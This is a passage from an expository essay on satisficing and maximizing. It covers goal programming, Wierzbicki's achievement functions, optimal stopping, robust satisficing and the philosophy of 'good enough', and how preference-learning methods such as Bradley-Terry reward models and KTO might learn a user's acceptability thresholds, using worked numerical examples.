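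Bouyssou doesn't think there is a "true" threshold to discover. The decision maker is often a remote body, such as a state or a firm, whose preferences may be only partly formed, and he sees the method as a convention that helps to structure them. He therefore recommends checking how the result changes with other plausible settings. Agreement on a threshold reached this way is weak evidence that people had one in mind beforehand.

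### Measuring the distance to a target

The American researchers Abraham Charnes and William Cooper date goal programming to about 1952 and its name to about 1961. In *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations* (1975), they describe its aim as meeting a set of goals as closely as possible. For each goal, the method splits any difference between the score and the target into a shortfall or an excess:

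score + shortfall − excess = target

It then looks for the option with the smallest weighted total:

minimize the sum over all goals of (weight × shortfall + weight × excess)

The weights on shortfall and excess can differ. If exceeding a target does no harm, the weight on excess is zero. With targets of 50 and equal weights on shortfalls, Acorn and Bramble each score 30, while Clover and Dill score 0. Goal programming can also rank the options when none meets every target, because it measures how far each one misses.

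Adding up shortfalls can bring back the problems of a weighted sum. If the school sets every target at 100, all scores fall short, and a point gained on any of them reduces the total equally. Bramble then wins with a total shortfall of 105, against 110 for Acorn and 120 for Clover. One remedy is to minimize the largest shortfall instead. Clover then wins because its largest shortfall is 45, while Acorn and Bramble each have one of 80. *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support* (Ogryczak and Lahoda, 1992) describes this version along with the standard one.

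Charnes and Cooper also allow "preemptive" weights, under which no improvement on a less important goal can make up for a shortfall on a more important one. This builds a lexicographic order into goal programming. A goal can also be a range. In a US Coast Guard programme against oil spills, one goal was to monitor between 20% and 40% of oil transfers. All values in that range counted as equally good, and the formula penalized values outside it. The formula's shape reflected both how confident managers were about the effect of monitoring on spills and their own preferences.

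### The trouble with low targets

Clover is better than Dill on every criterion, but goal programming with targets of 50 gives the school no reason to prefer it. If the school also penalizes excess and weights all deviations equally, the method selects Dill, which has a total deviation of 10. Clover's total is 30 because its better food and lower price are penalized.

Ogryczak and Lahoda call this failure to rule out dominated options the most serious weakness of goal programming. It can occur even when the targets can't all be met at once. In their example, someone wants to keep two costs low. The first has a target of 0 but can't go below 1, and the second has a target of 3. Goal programming accepts costs of 1 and 3 although costs of 1 and 2 are available, because reducing the second cost below its target doesn't improve the score.

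How much this matters depends on why the school chose 50. If it has no use for higher scores, it loses nothing by hiring Dill. Dill may also have an advantage that the criteria leave out, such as a kitchen next door. But if the school set its targets low only because it didn't know what was available, hiring Dill is a mistake. Simon's satisficer risks this mistake in return for a shorter search, but a school that already has all four sets of scores saves no searching by stopping at Dill.

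### Improving beyond the target

Wierzbicki proposed a solution in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (1980). He imagined a boss who sets aspiration levels and a staff who work out plans to meet them. If the levels are out of reach, the staff propose a plan that comes as close as possible. If the levels are just within reach, the staff propose a plan that matches them, and if there is room to do better, one that exceeds the levels. The boss can accept the plan or change the levels and ask for another.

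In software, an "achievement function" takes the place of the staff's judgement. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, gives a simple version:

achievement = smallest value of (score − target) + ε × sum of all values of (score − target)

Here ε is a small positive number. The software looks for the option with the highest achievement. With targets of 50 and ε at 0.01, the results for the four companies are as follows.

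| Company | Price minus target | Nutrition minus target | Taste minus target | Achievement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acorn | 45 | 25 | −30 | −29.60 |
| Bramble | −30 | 30 | 45 | −29.55 |
| Clover | 5 | 20 | 5 | 5.30 |
| Dill | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Clover wins because the result depends mostly on each company's weakest criterion relative to its target. The small sum separates companies that tie on their weakest criterion. Without it, a company with Clover's price and taste but a nutrition score of only 60 would tie with Clover. The sum also allows a little compensation between criteria. With ε at 0.01, a one-point loss on the weakest criterion is worthwhile only if the others gain more than 101 points in total.

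The school can change which company is chosen by moving its targets. If it sets them at Acorn's scores, Acorn's achievement is 0 and every other company's is negative. Wierzbicki proved that users can select undominated options this way even when the set of available results is not convex, although the version with ε excludes some options that involve extreme trade-offs. The school can therefore select Clover, which it could not do with any weighted sum.

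Ogryczak and Lahoda show that the method is close to goal programming, which traditionally allows no negative weights. The crucial change is to give a negative weight to deviations on the good side of a target, so that exceeding the target improves the result. They prove that, with this change and a rule for breaking ties, the method never selects a dominated option.

The change removes Simon's stopping rule. Wierzbicki's software scores every option and looks for the highest score, as a maximizer does. It uses the targets to balance the goals rather than to decide when to stop improving. Wierzbicki acknowledged that this behaviour is "in a sense similar to perfect rationality" and called it "quasi-satisficing".

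Wierzbicki's method still doesn't require the school to say how much taste a given saving is worth, and the school can change its targets as it learns what is available. Wierzbicki argued that a program should follow such simple instructions rather than try to guess the user's utility function. But some trade-offs are still hidden in the scales. Comparing a 30-point miss on price with a 30-point miss on taste makes sense only if points on the two scales are comparable. If the school halved its price scores and its price target, Bramble's miss would shrink to 15 points and Bramble would move well ahead of Acorn.

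The method also suits satiable goals poorly. To rule out dominated options, the achievement function must keep rising with every criterion that the user wants to increase. The software would therefore still favour larger flats, even though the piano owner has no use for more than 50 square metres. Wierzbicki also lets users hold a criterion near a chosen level, but the software would then rank 60 square metres below 50, and the piano owner doesn't think the larger flat is worse. He would do better to remove size from the goals and return to a plain cut-off that requires at least 50 square metres.

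## Is a threshold part of what people want, or a way to save effort?

The piano owner and the renter who settles for 50 square metres to avoid more viewings could give an AI assistant the same instruction, but only the renter would want it to keep looking after it finds a flat that meets the threshold.

If most thresholds are like hers, an assistant that treats them as final will give people less than they want, but if most are like his, exceeding them achieves nothing. Telling the two kinds apart requires some account of where thresholds come from.

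### Thresholds that come from maximizing

Economists have worked out the effort-saving account in detail. The optimal stopping rule for the students' sums carries over to any search in which a person pays for each look and can always go back to the best option so far. It gives her a reservation value, z, at which she should stop:

cost of one look = sum over all values x above z of (probability of x × (x − z))

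Values below z don't appear because she would ignore them and keep what she has.

Say she is looking for a holiday cottage. After subtracting the rent, each cottage is worth between €0 and €100 to her, with every value equally likely, and an enquiry takes €2 worth of her time. If her best find so far is worth z, the next cottage has a (100 − z)/100 chance of beating it, and when it does, the average improvement is (100 − z)/2. The expected improvement is therefore (100 − z)²/200. This equals €2 when z is 80, so her reservation value is €80. If an assistant can make the same enquiry for 2 cents, the reservation value rises to €98.

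| | She searches herself | Assistant copies her threshold | Assistant uses the best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of an enquiry | €2 | €0.02 | €0.02 |
| Accepts anything worth | €80 | €80 | €98 |
| Average number of enquiries | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Average value of the cottage | €90 | €90 | €99 |
| Average value minus search costs | €80 | €89.90 | €98 |

The assistant that copies her threshold saves her nearly €10 in enquiries but loses about €8 by stopping too early.

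Delay lowers the threshold. In *Optimal Search and One-Sided Search* (2015), a set of lecture slides, a later result counts for only a fraction β of its value, and the condition becomes:

cost of one look = β × expected improvement − (1 − β) × z

If waiting for each owner's reply takes 2% off the value of whatever she ends up with, β is 0.98 and she should accept any cottage worth about €73 or more.

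*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) extended the rule to options with different odds and costs. Each option gets its own reservation value. The searcher starts with the highest and stops when her best find is worth more than the reservation value of every option she has not examined. Suppose she has two leads, and checking either costs €2. A cousin's cottage is worth €50 or €70, with equal probability. A villa is worth €100, but there is only a 10% chance that it is still free. The reservation values are €66 for the cottage and €80 for the villa, so she should ask about the villa first, although the cottage is worth six times as much on average.

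People may use a threshold even when they want only the best option. In the "secretary problem", an employer interviews applicants in random order, has to accept or reject each one on the spot, and wants the highest possible chance of hiring the best. Artinger and colleagues explain that the optimal policy is to reject roughly the first 37% and then hire the first applicant who is better than all of them. The employer behaves like a satisficer by accepting the first applicant who passes a threshold, even though the goal is to hire the best one.

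A threshold in someone's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that her goal can be fully satisfied. But if the threshold comes from the effort of searching, it should rise when searching gets easier, as the students' levels did when the sums were shorter.

### The cost of working out when to stop

Simon's doubt that house sellers have the information to calculate their best acceptance price applies here too. The woman looking for a cottage needs to know that values are spread evenly from €0 to €100. If the best cottage on the market is worth €70, her threshold of €80 will keep her searching forever, even though she should accept anything above about €53.

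She could study the market before she starts, but that takes effort too, and she would have to decide how much to study. The economist John Conlisk argued in 1996 that if calculation takes effort, so does calculating how much to calculate, and the problem returns at every level. Eventually a person has to stop without having worked out whether this is the best place to stop.

Conlisk's regress is a serious problem for the view that people maximize once the effort of choosing is counted, but it gives little support to the idea that their goals are satiable. Someone who settles on a threshold of €60 because it feels about right would still rather have a cottage worth €90. People can also arrive at a good threshold without calculating it. Artinger and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants came close to the optimal stopping rule once they had enough experience to learn from.

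An AI assistant faces the same regress, though each step takes it far less effort. Some problems are also too large for any machine to search completely. Even the strongest chess programs don't examine every continuation of a game. An assistant may therefore need its own rules for when to stop searching, but it has no reason to copy those of a person for whom searching takes a hundred times as much effort.

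### When the odds are unknown

So far, satisficing has been described as at best a lower-effort substitute for finding the best option. After surveying more than sixty years of research, Artinger and colleagues concluded that this is true in some situations but not others. Under what they call risk, a person knows the options, the possible outcomes and the probabilities. Maximizing is then the standard, and someone who satisfices when all the options are in front of her will usually do worse. Under uncertainty, nobody can list everything that might happen. Simple rules with cut-offs then often do as well as complicated methods, and sometimes better, even without counting the effort they save.

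The explanation comes from statistics. The average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise that nobody could predict

Bias is the distance between a rule's average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much the rule's predictions change with the data it learned from.

Suppose a shopkeeper wants to estimate how many umbrellas she sells on an average rainy day. The true average is 20, and daily sales have a variance of 36. If she always guesses 18, her squared bias is 4 and her variance is zero. If she averages her past sales instead, she has no bias, but her variance is 36 divided by the number of rainy days on record. With four days of records, the average has an expected squared error of 9, compared with 4 for the fixed guess, so the fixed guess is better. With nine days the methods are equal, and with 36 days the average is better because its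 expected squared error falls to 1.

Simple rules do well when data are scarce, and also when one piece of evidence outweighs the rest. If a formula gives four yes-or-no clues the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, each weight exceeds the sum of the smaller ones, so the highest-weighted clue on which two options differ always decides the comparison. A rule that looks only at that clue therefore gives the same answer as the full formula. In half of the 51 real-world data sets that Şimşek (2013) examined, the two kinds of rule agreed on 90% of comparisons.

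In marketing, for example, managers often predict that a customer will buy again if her last purchase was within a set number of days, and otherwise not. Wübben and von Wangenheim (2008) found that this cut-off predicted at least as well as the sophisticated statistical model they had expected to do better, in all three industries they studied. In finance, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared elaborate investment methods with splitting the money equally among all the assets. They estimated that with 25 assets, the standard optimizing method would need about 250 years of stock data to do better than equal splitting. But as Artinger and colleagues acknowledge, equal splitting has no threshold, so this result is evidence for simple rules in general, not specifically for satisficing.

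Across 63 data sets, Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) found that simple rules were effective with little training data but lost their advantage as the samples grew. An AI system that has learned from millions of cases will often gain less from such rules than a marketing manager does.

Most of these cut-offs also apply to evidence rather than goals. The marketing manager uses a cut-off in days to predict which customers will buy, but he would like to be right about every customer. Artinger and colleagues note that researchers tested such rules mostly on questions with a correct answer because this was convenient, although people could also use them to choose what they prefer.

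Used-car dealers come closer to satisficing on a goal, but their threshold is a way to find a price in a market they can't predict. Artinger and Gigerenzer (2016) found that nearly all the dealers they studied started with a high price and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Dealers with more local competition waited less time before each cut. A dealer asking €9,000 would still be delighted to get €10,000.

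Taxi drivers are harder to classify. Most end their shifts after a fixed number of hours or a fixed amount of income, and their hourly earnings are so unpredictable that a more sophisticated rule might not help much. A driver who goes home at €200 may have all he needs for the day, or he may use €200 as a simple way of dividing his time between work and rest. Artinger and colleagues suggest something closer to the second explanation. The driver would presumably keep a €50 tip from his last passenger, which suggests that he still values money beyond €200.

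### Choosing what survives the largest error

Simon recommended satisficing because minds are limited. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, argue that even an ideal reasoner should sometimes satisfice, because the information needed for maximizing does not exist. Even with more computing power, a 17-year-old choosing a college can't know whether the best biology professor will leave, or how much she will still care about biology in two years. If the paper is right, people would still have this reason to use a threshold even if an AI assistant made search effortless.

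They call their alternative robust satisficing. The chooser first decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that stays good enough under the widest range of conditions. Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory defines an option's robustness as the largest error in the chooser's estimates at which the result is still acceptable.

Suppose a saver needs €1 million when she retires. Her best estimate is that fund A will give her €1.4 million and fund B €1.2 million. Each percentage point by which economic growth falls short of the forecast takes €200,000 off fund A and €50,000 off fund B. For losses in a straight line like these:

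robustness = (estimated result − required result) / loss per point of error

Fund A can survive an error of 2 points and fund B an error of 4, so the saver chooses B, although A has the higher estimate. If she needs €1.15 million, A survives an error of 1.25 points and B only 1 point, so she chooses A. Her target affects which fund she buys even though she would welcome more money in either case. The theory still involves some maximizing, as Schwartz and colleagues accept, because she picks the fund that makes her most confident of having enough.

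Schwartz and colleagues use the example of two American colleges to answer the objection that "the widest range of conditions" is just another way of talking about probability. If Brown has three field biologists and Swarthmore has one, then Brown can lose more of them and still suit the student. She doesn't need to know how likely any of them is to leave.

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise the same worry about Robust Decision Making, a related method developed at the research organization RAND. Analysts using it simulate a policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well across a wide range of them. To say that one policy succeeds in more futures than another, they need a way to measure sets of futures, and the natural measure treats all futures as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad find this objection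 hard to answer.

The reply about the colleges works when all the options face the same kind of error. Both funds depend on growth, so surviving a 4-point error is better than surviving a 2-point error, whatever the odds. But if fund B depended on inflation instead, the saver would have to compare 4 points of inflation with 2 points of growth. She probably could not do that without some idea of which error is more likely.

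Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why we should count the futures in which a policy is acceptable rather than those in which it is best. They answer with an analogy to voting. Suppose one of three climate policies is best in four out of ten futures and disastrous in the other six, while another is best in only three but acceptable in all ten. If each future counts as one vote for the policy that is best in it, the first policy may win. Under approval voting, where voters can support every candidate they find acceptable, the second beats the first by ten votes to four. In this example, the "good enough" threshold stops a policy from winning just because it does well in a few futures.

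On this view, several policies may pass. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the chooser could then decide between them on other grounds, for example by dropping any policy that another one dominates. That suits people who still want more once they have enough. An assistant could do the same for the saver by first checking which funds are safe against large errors and then looking for the highest return among them. It would be using a threshold to deal with its own ignorance, without assuming that she wouldn't want a second million.

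### Is it ever rational to refuse something better?

The philosopher Michael Slote made a bolder claim in *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984). As Mogensen and Thorstad describe his position, a person may rationally sell her house for a large sum even if she would prefer more and could get it with no extra effort. Slote also imagined an office worker who has had a good lunch and leaves a free snack within reach uneaten because he is fine as he is. He would enjoy the snack, and he isn't on a diet or worried about spoiling his dinner. Slote saw nothing irrational in his choice.

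Philip Pettit replied in the same volume that a person needs a reason to turn down an option they know is better. "It's good enough" can't be that reason, because the higher price for the house is good enough too.

Slote's snack example is more persuasive than his house sale, but perhaps only because we can easily imagine that the office worker doesn't want the snack. He may like being moderate, or he may have had enough pleasure from food for one afternoon. If so, the snack isn't better by his own standards, and his goal is satiable. The house sale leaves less room for such explanations. A seller has offers of €300,000 and €320,000 from equally pleasant buyers, says she would prefer the larger sum, and accepts the smaller one. Most people would assume she had left out a reason. Even if she hadn't, an assistant that told her about the higher offer would be serving her stated preference.

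In *Satisficing as a Humanly Rational Strategy* (2004), David Schmidtz defends satisficing on more modest grounds. A person has many goals but limited time and money, so she may settle for enough on some goals to do better in her life as a whole. She stops looking for a dentist after finding a decent one because she has other things to do. If a friend then recommends a better dentist who is just as close and cheap, her strategy gives her no reason to refuse.

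Schmidtz's account also treats a threshold as a way to save effort, but it adds a complication for an assistant, because a threshold can save more than search effort. Someone may limit her spending on wine to €30 a month so that she has money for concerts. She still has that reason for her limit if an assistant effortlessly finds her a superb bottle for €60. But if an observer saw only her wine purchases, she would seem to have no use for better wine.

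### "Good enough" as a moral standard

James Dreier answers Slote in a 2004 paper, *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*. Morality is only one source of reasons. Someone who gives €100 to a charity knows that €1,000 would do more good, but she also has reasons of her own to keep the other €900, and morality can allow her to act on them. Rationality is supposed to take all her reasons into account. Once she has weighed them all and found one option better, she has no reason left that could justify choosing the other. So people can have duties with thresholds even if their preferences have none.

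Satisficing consequentialism is an attempt to build such a threshold into ethics. Consequentialists judge actions by their results. In its usual form, consequentialism requires people to produce the best results they can, which might mean giving away most of what they own. The satisficing version requires only results that are good enough.

Bradley (2006) argues in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* that every version of the theory he could formulate permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose that saving five of eight swimmers counts as good enough, and an automatic rescue boat is about to save all eight. A lifeguard could switch off the boat, save five swimmers himself and still meet the standard. Some defenders add that a person may fall short of the best only to avoid a personal sacrifice, but Bradley argues that this doesn't solve the problem.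 *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers, 2010) offers a qualified defence of a version designed to meet Bradley's criteria.

In *Satisficing by Effort* (2011), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell accepts Bradley's objection to thresholds on results and proposes another repair, a limit on effort. On his view, morality can demand only so much effort from a person, but within that limit she has to do as much good as she can. The lifeguard now acts wrongly, because leaving the boat switched on would have been no harder. Saving five lives no longer counts as enough. The limit is there because effort is hard on people, and that reason may not apply to a machine.

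Bradley's objection doesn't apply to satiable goals. If someone walled off ten of the piano owner's sixty square metres, he would lose nothing he cares about. But the objection does apply when a threshold is set on something people want more of. An AI system whose utility function is flat above five rescued swimmers has no reason to leave the boat running after the fifth rescue, even if the boat would save more people.

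### Enough respect, and no more

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, brought satisficing into the discussion of AI alignment in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He starts from reinforcement learning, which has much the same maximizing structure as act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. He therefore expects developers to find it easier to align AI with theories of this kind than with others. His first example of a theory that fits less easily is satisficing, which he says requires only that people have enough of certain goods. For instance, people might want an AI system to treat them with sufficient respect, but not to be so deferential that other values suffer.

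Gabriel adds that satisficing may partly solve the safety problems of strong optimization, and he mentions quantilizers as a way to achieve this. He makes these points in a single paragraph and doesn't develop them. He also presents satisficing as an alternative to consequentialism and cites the exchange between Slote and Pettit, although they were debating a form of consequentialism.

In his example of respect, deference has a best range, because an assistant that apologizes in every sentence is worse than one that apologizes once. The piano owner's preference has a different shape, because extra space does him no harm. Deference can also be like the wine budget, because more of it can get in the way of other goals, such as telling a user that she is wrong. A developer could write a reward for any of these cases, since a reward can level off, or rise and then fall. It is harder to find out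 which shape people's preferences have and where "enough" begins.

The idea that everyone should have enough also leaves open what the system should do when that is impossible. If developers trained it to maximize the number of people above the threshold, it would first help those just below the threshold, because they need the least to reach it. It could even increase that number by taking from the people furthest below, who would fall short either way, and giving to those closest to the threshold.

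## What can choices reveal about a person who satisfices?

A developer has to infer what a person considers good enough from the person's choices. This requires a model of how people choose, and the same choices can suggest different preferences under different models.

Suppose a cook asks an AI system for a lentil soup recipe and gets four. They are worth 9, 7, 3 and 1 to her on some scale of quality, and she will accept any recipe worth at least 6. An observer sees which recipes she picks but not the numbers.

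### The noisy maximizer

A common assumption is that people try to pick the best option and sometimes fail. The probability that they choose an option is then proportional to:

e^(β × reward)

This β measures how reliably a person picks the better option and is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the best. With two options and β = 1, the rule is the Bradley-Terry formula.

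Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this rule from satisficing. They start with a person whose choices are worth, on average, a fixed amount ε less than the best option:

average reward = best reward − ε

Many patterns of choice have the same average. To avoid assuming anything else about the person, they take the most random pattern, meaning the one with the highest entropy:

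entropy = −(sum over options of p × ln p)

For a given average reward, entropy is highest when ln p equals β × reward plus a constant, where p is the probability of choosing an option and the constant is the same for every option. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the noisy maximizer's rule. Each ε has exactly one matching β, because raising β always raises the average reward.

If the cook picked at random, her recipes would be worth 5 on average, so an ε of 4 matches a β of 0. An ε of 1 matches a β of about 0.44, and an ε of 0.25 matches a β of about 1. Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and noisy maximizing are "in fact equivalent".

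### An average is not a cut-off

Simon's satisficer always picks an option above a threshold, whereas the equation restricts only the average. If the cook is equally likely to choose either acceptable recipe, her average is 8. A noisy maximizer can reach the same average in a different way.

| Quality of recipe | Cook with a threshold of 6 | Noisy maximizer with the same average |
| --- | --- | --- |
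| 9 | 50% | 66% |
| 7 | 50% | 27% |
| 3 | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 0% | 2% |

The noisy maximizer favours the best recipe over the second best by about 2.4 to 1, or by about 7.4 to 1 if β is 1, but the cook chooses the two equally often. No β fits her behaviour, because the recipes worth 9 and 7 are equally likely only at β = 0, and then the recipes worth 3 and 1 are as likely as those two.

The two also react differently to new options. If someone adds a recipe worth 20, a person with an ε of 1 has to average 19 and will nearly always choose the new one. The cook would still accept any of the three recipes worth more than 6.

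The maximum-entropy principle doesn't cause the mismatch. If the rule is that every choice must be worth at least 6, the principle gives each acceptable recipe an equal chance, which is how the cook behaves. The claimed equivalence therefore holds for an average shortfall, but not for a cut-off.

A noisy-maximizer model may still fit a crowd's choices fairly well. If a fifth of a group have thresholds between 7 and 9, and everyone else accepts both recipes and splits evenly between them, the better recipe gets 60% of the votes. Its lead depends on how many people's thresholds lie between the two recipes, so it is weak evidence of how much better any of them finds it.

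*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) draws a similar distinction for systems that learn by watching people do things such as driving. It treats a person's actions as acceptable to that person, not as close to the best possible. A learner that matches the person's expected reward reaches the aspiration level only on average, so some of its attempts may fall well short.

### What comparisons show about four recipes

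Suppose a developer shows the cook two recipes at a time and she has to pick one. If both pass her threshold or both fail, she tosses a coin.

Her choices split evenly between the recipes at 9 and 7, and also between those at 3 and 1. The developer can't tell from either split which recipe is better, or whether the pair is good or bad. If the developer collects only one vote on a pair, a random choice will look like a preference.

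In the other four pairs, exactly one recipe passes and she always picks it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that she picks it in any one pair is 99.3% if it scores 5 points higher than the other recipe and 99.995% if it scores 10 points higher. A larger gap always fits her choices slightly better, so no finite gap fits best. The gap a reward model learns depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores.

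If she slips in one comparison out of a hundred, the best-fitting gap is ln 99, or about 4.6 points. If she slips in one out of a thousand, it is about 6.9. The gap reflects how careful she is. It is the same for options of quality 7 and 3 as for options of quality 9 and 1, although the second pair differs by twice as much.

With enough votes, a reward model could still learn that the 9 and the 7 are equally acceptable. In practice, it may give equally acceptable answers different scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) considers answers whose true value is always a whole number, and a reward model whose errors are smaller than half a point. Such a model correctly ranks any two answers of different value, but gives different scores to answers of equal value.

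Treating close scores as ties makes the model less likely to separate equal options, but it also makes the model miss some real differences. Suppose the errors are spread evenly over their range and the developer ignores score differences of less than half a point. The model then still separates 25% of equal pairs, and it correctly separates only 87.5% of pairs that are one point apart.

### Two cooks, one set of data

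The first cook is feeding children who notice only whether the soup is edible, so she doesn't benefit from quality above 6. A second cook would enjoy the best soup, but she stops reading at the first recipe that is good enough. If the recipes appear in random order, each cook chooses the recipe rated 9 half the time and the one rated 7 half the time, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. An assistant that learns to treat the two recipes as equal serves the first cook perfectly, but the second cook's dinners are on average one point worse than they could be.

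We can't tell the two cooks apart by having them choose between bad recipes. Either cook, after reading both recipes, might choose the 3 over the 1. The first cook has no use for anything above a 6, but can still care about differences below it.

The order in which people look at options can show that someone stopped early, but both cooks may stop at the same recipe. The free swap described earlier would tell them apart, because only the second cook would have a reason to trade the 7 for the 9.

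An observer could also watch when the same person stops searching under different conditions. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a set of inequalities that can be solved only if a person's stopping decisions across several environments fit optimal stopping. The observer can also use a solution to reconstruct the person's costs. For example, if the second cook's threshold rose when every recipe came with a one-line summary, that would suggest effort had kept the threshold low.

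The second cook's choices can also lead a reward model to score the worse recipe higher. If the 7 appears before the 9 in 80% of comparisons, she picks the 7 in 80% of them, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of 1.4 points. Showing the recipes in random order removes this false lead but doesn't reveal that she would prefer the 9.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that this problem is general. Comparisons alone usually cannot separate what people value from what they pay attention to and what they choose by default. If attention varies, standard reward models can rank answers wrongly. Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models. The votes contained more cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) than chance would explain, and no single score can represent a cycle.

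In a separate case study of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that response times and eye movements gave information about the size of the difference that the choices did not. These measures could also help interpret the cooks' choices. An even split between the recipes is better evidence of indifference if the cooks read both closely than if they only glanced at the first.

### When the model of the person is wrong

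If people would call some pairs a tie but have to pick a winner, real differences look smaller. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate by how much, assuming that people toss a coin when they would rather declare a tie. They use a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with a parameter θ for how readily people see ties:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θ × e^r(B))

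At θ = 1 this is the ordinary formula. At θ = 3, a judge calls two equally good answers a tie half the time. If one answer is really 2 points better, she prefers it 71% of the time, prefers the other 4% of the time and calls a tie 25% of the time. If she has to choose, the better answer wins about 83% of the time, and an ordinary reward model estimates the gap at only 1.6 points.

Allowing ties corrects this bias but doesn't model a threshold. In this formula, as in the tie models that *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts for training, ties are most likely when two scores are close. The first cook always treats recipes worth 9 and 7 as tied, but never recipes worth 6.5 and 5.5, even though their scores are closer. The formula could fit her choices only if every recipe above 6 had the same score.

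Jeon and colleagues ran a simulation that shows when a wrong model does the most harm. A person watched a robot cross a grid with patches of lava and could either correct its route or switch it off. The robot can learn from which option the person chose, as well as from the correction itself. If the person switched it off instead of correcting it, perhaps every corrected route led through lava.

Robots that relied on this reasoning formed very inaccurate beliefs about the reward and performed much worse when the simulated person was in fact deciding at random between correcting them and switching them off. If the person was at least moderately deliberate, it mattered little whether the robot knew exactly how deliberate. The serious mistake was treating a random decision as evidence about the reward, and a reward model makes the same mistake when it learns from the cook's coin tosses. Jeon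 and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human could infer a worse reward than a designer would write by hand.

### Asking whether an answer is acceptable

Comparisons can't show where "good enough" begins, even if people fit the noisy-maximizer model perfectly, because only differences in score affect their choices. If all four recipes were worth 3 points less, the choices would be the same, but only one recipe would still be worth at least 6.

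Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, solve this by letting judges reject every answer. They define the score of an answer as:

score = ln(probability of choosing the answer / probability of rejecting all of them)

If people choose a recipe 73% of the time and reject everything 27% of the time, its score is about 1. A positive score means the answer is acceptable, and what counts as acceptable can differ from prompt to prompt. Some earlier data already contained this information. Rho and Lee note that judges for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark both answers as invalid, but those cases were removed before training.

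One test of the method used continuations of film reviews, with simulated judges who counted positive sentiment as acceptable. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 continuations produced 210 false acceptances across 1,000 prompts, compared with 104 when the system wrote only one. Working in two batches of 16 with a stricter cut-off reduced the number to 63. Because the judges were simulated, the test shows that the method can find a threshold of acceptability when there is one, but it doesn't show whether people have such a threshold.

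The model also still assumes that more is better above the threshold. It locates the first cook's threshold but predicts that she will choose the 9 over the 7 by 7.4 to 1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) instead gives each output a probability that the user would find it acceptable, and a system can then either show the output or generate another. A recipe that is 99% likely to be acceptable still beats one that is 90% likely, but no recipe can score above 100%.

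People often accept more than one answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, had 20 Malaysians judge AI answers to questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each of 107 prompts, three people marked each of three answers separately as acceptable or not. They accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases and rejected all three in only 2%. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had majority approval. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the other answers that most judges accepted.

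The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If every answer had an independent 65% chance of approval from each person, about 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-approved answers. The participants also didn't say which of the acceptable answers they liked best, so someone who accepts both the 9 and the 7 may still prefer the 9.

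### Training on good and bad labels

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, trains a language model directly on answers that people have labelled good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues based it on prospect theory (*KTO*, 2024). In that theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky describe how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each further gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than equal gains.

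KTO first measures how much more likely an answer has become during training:

r = ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

The reference point, z, is the KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average of r over the trained model's own answers. Training then tries to maximize the following values, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x):

value of a good answer = λ_good × σ(β × (r − z))

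value of a bad answer = λ_bad × σ(β × (z − r))

The two λ settings determine how much good and bad examples count, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. Suppose β is 0.1 and both λs are 1. A good answer has a value of 0.5 when r equals z, 0.88 when r is 20 above z, and 0.99 when it is 50 above. Training therefore does little to raise the probability of an answer that is already far more likely than before. Making all answers of a certain style more likely doesn't increase their value much either, because z rises along with r.

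With the first cook's labels, KTO would treat the 9 and the 7 as equally good, which is what she wants. But in KTO the benefit levels off as an answer becomes more probable, not as it gets better. The reference point also comes from the model being trained and is not an estimate of anyone's aspiration level.

In most of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues took existing comparisons and labelled each winner good and each loser bad, instead of using real judgments of acceptability. They call this assumption naive. A recipe worth 7 would count as bad whenever it lost to one worth 9.

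Even so, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one test, replacing DPO with KTO raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 40% to 53.5%. In another, KTO used only one labelled answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. The resulting model's answers beat reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

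When the researchers replaced the curve that levels off with a straight line, the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 6.1%. They suggest that the curve helps because it makes training ignore examples that are very hard to fit, many of which may be mislabelled. This would help even if people's preferences don't level off.

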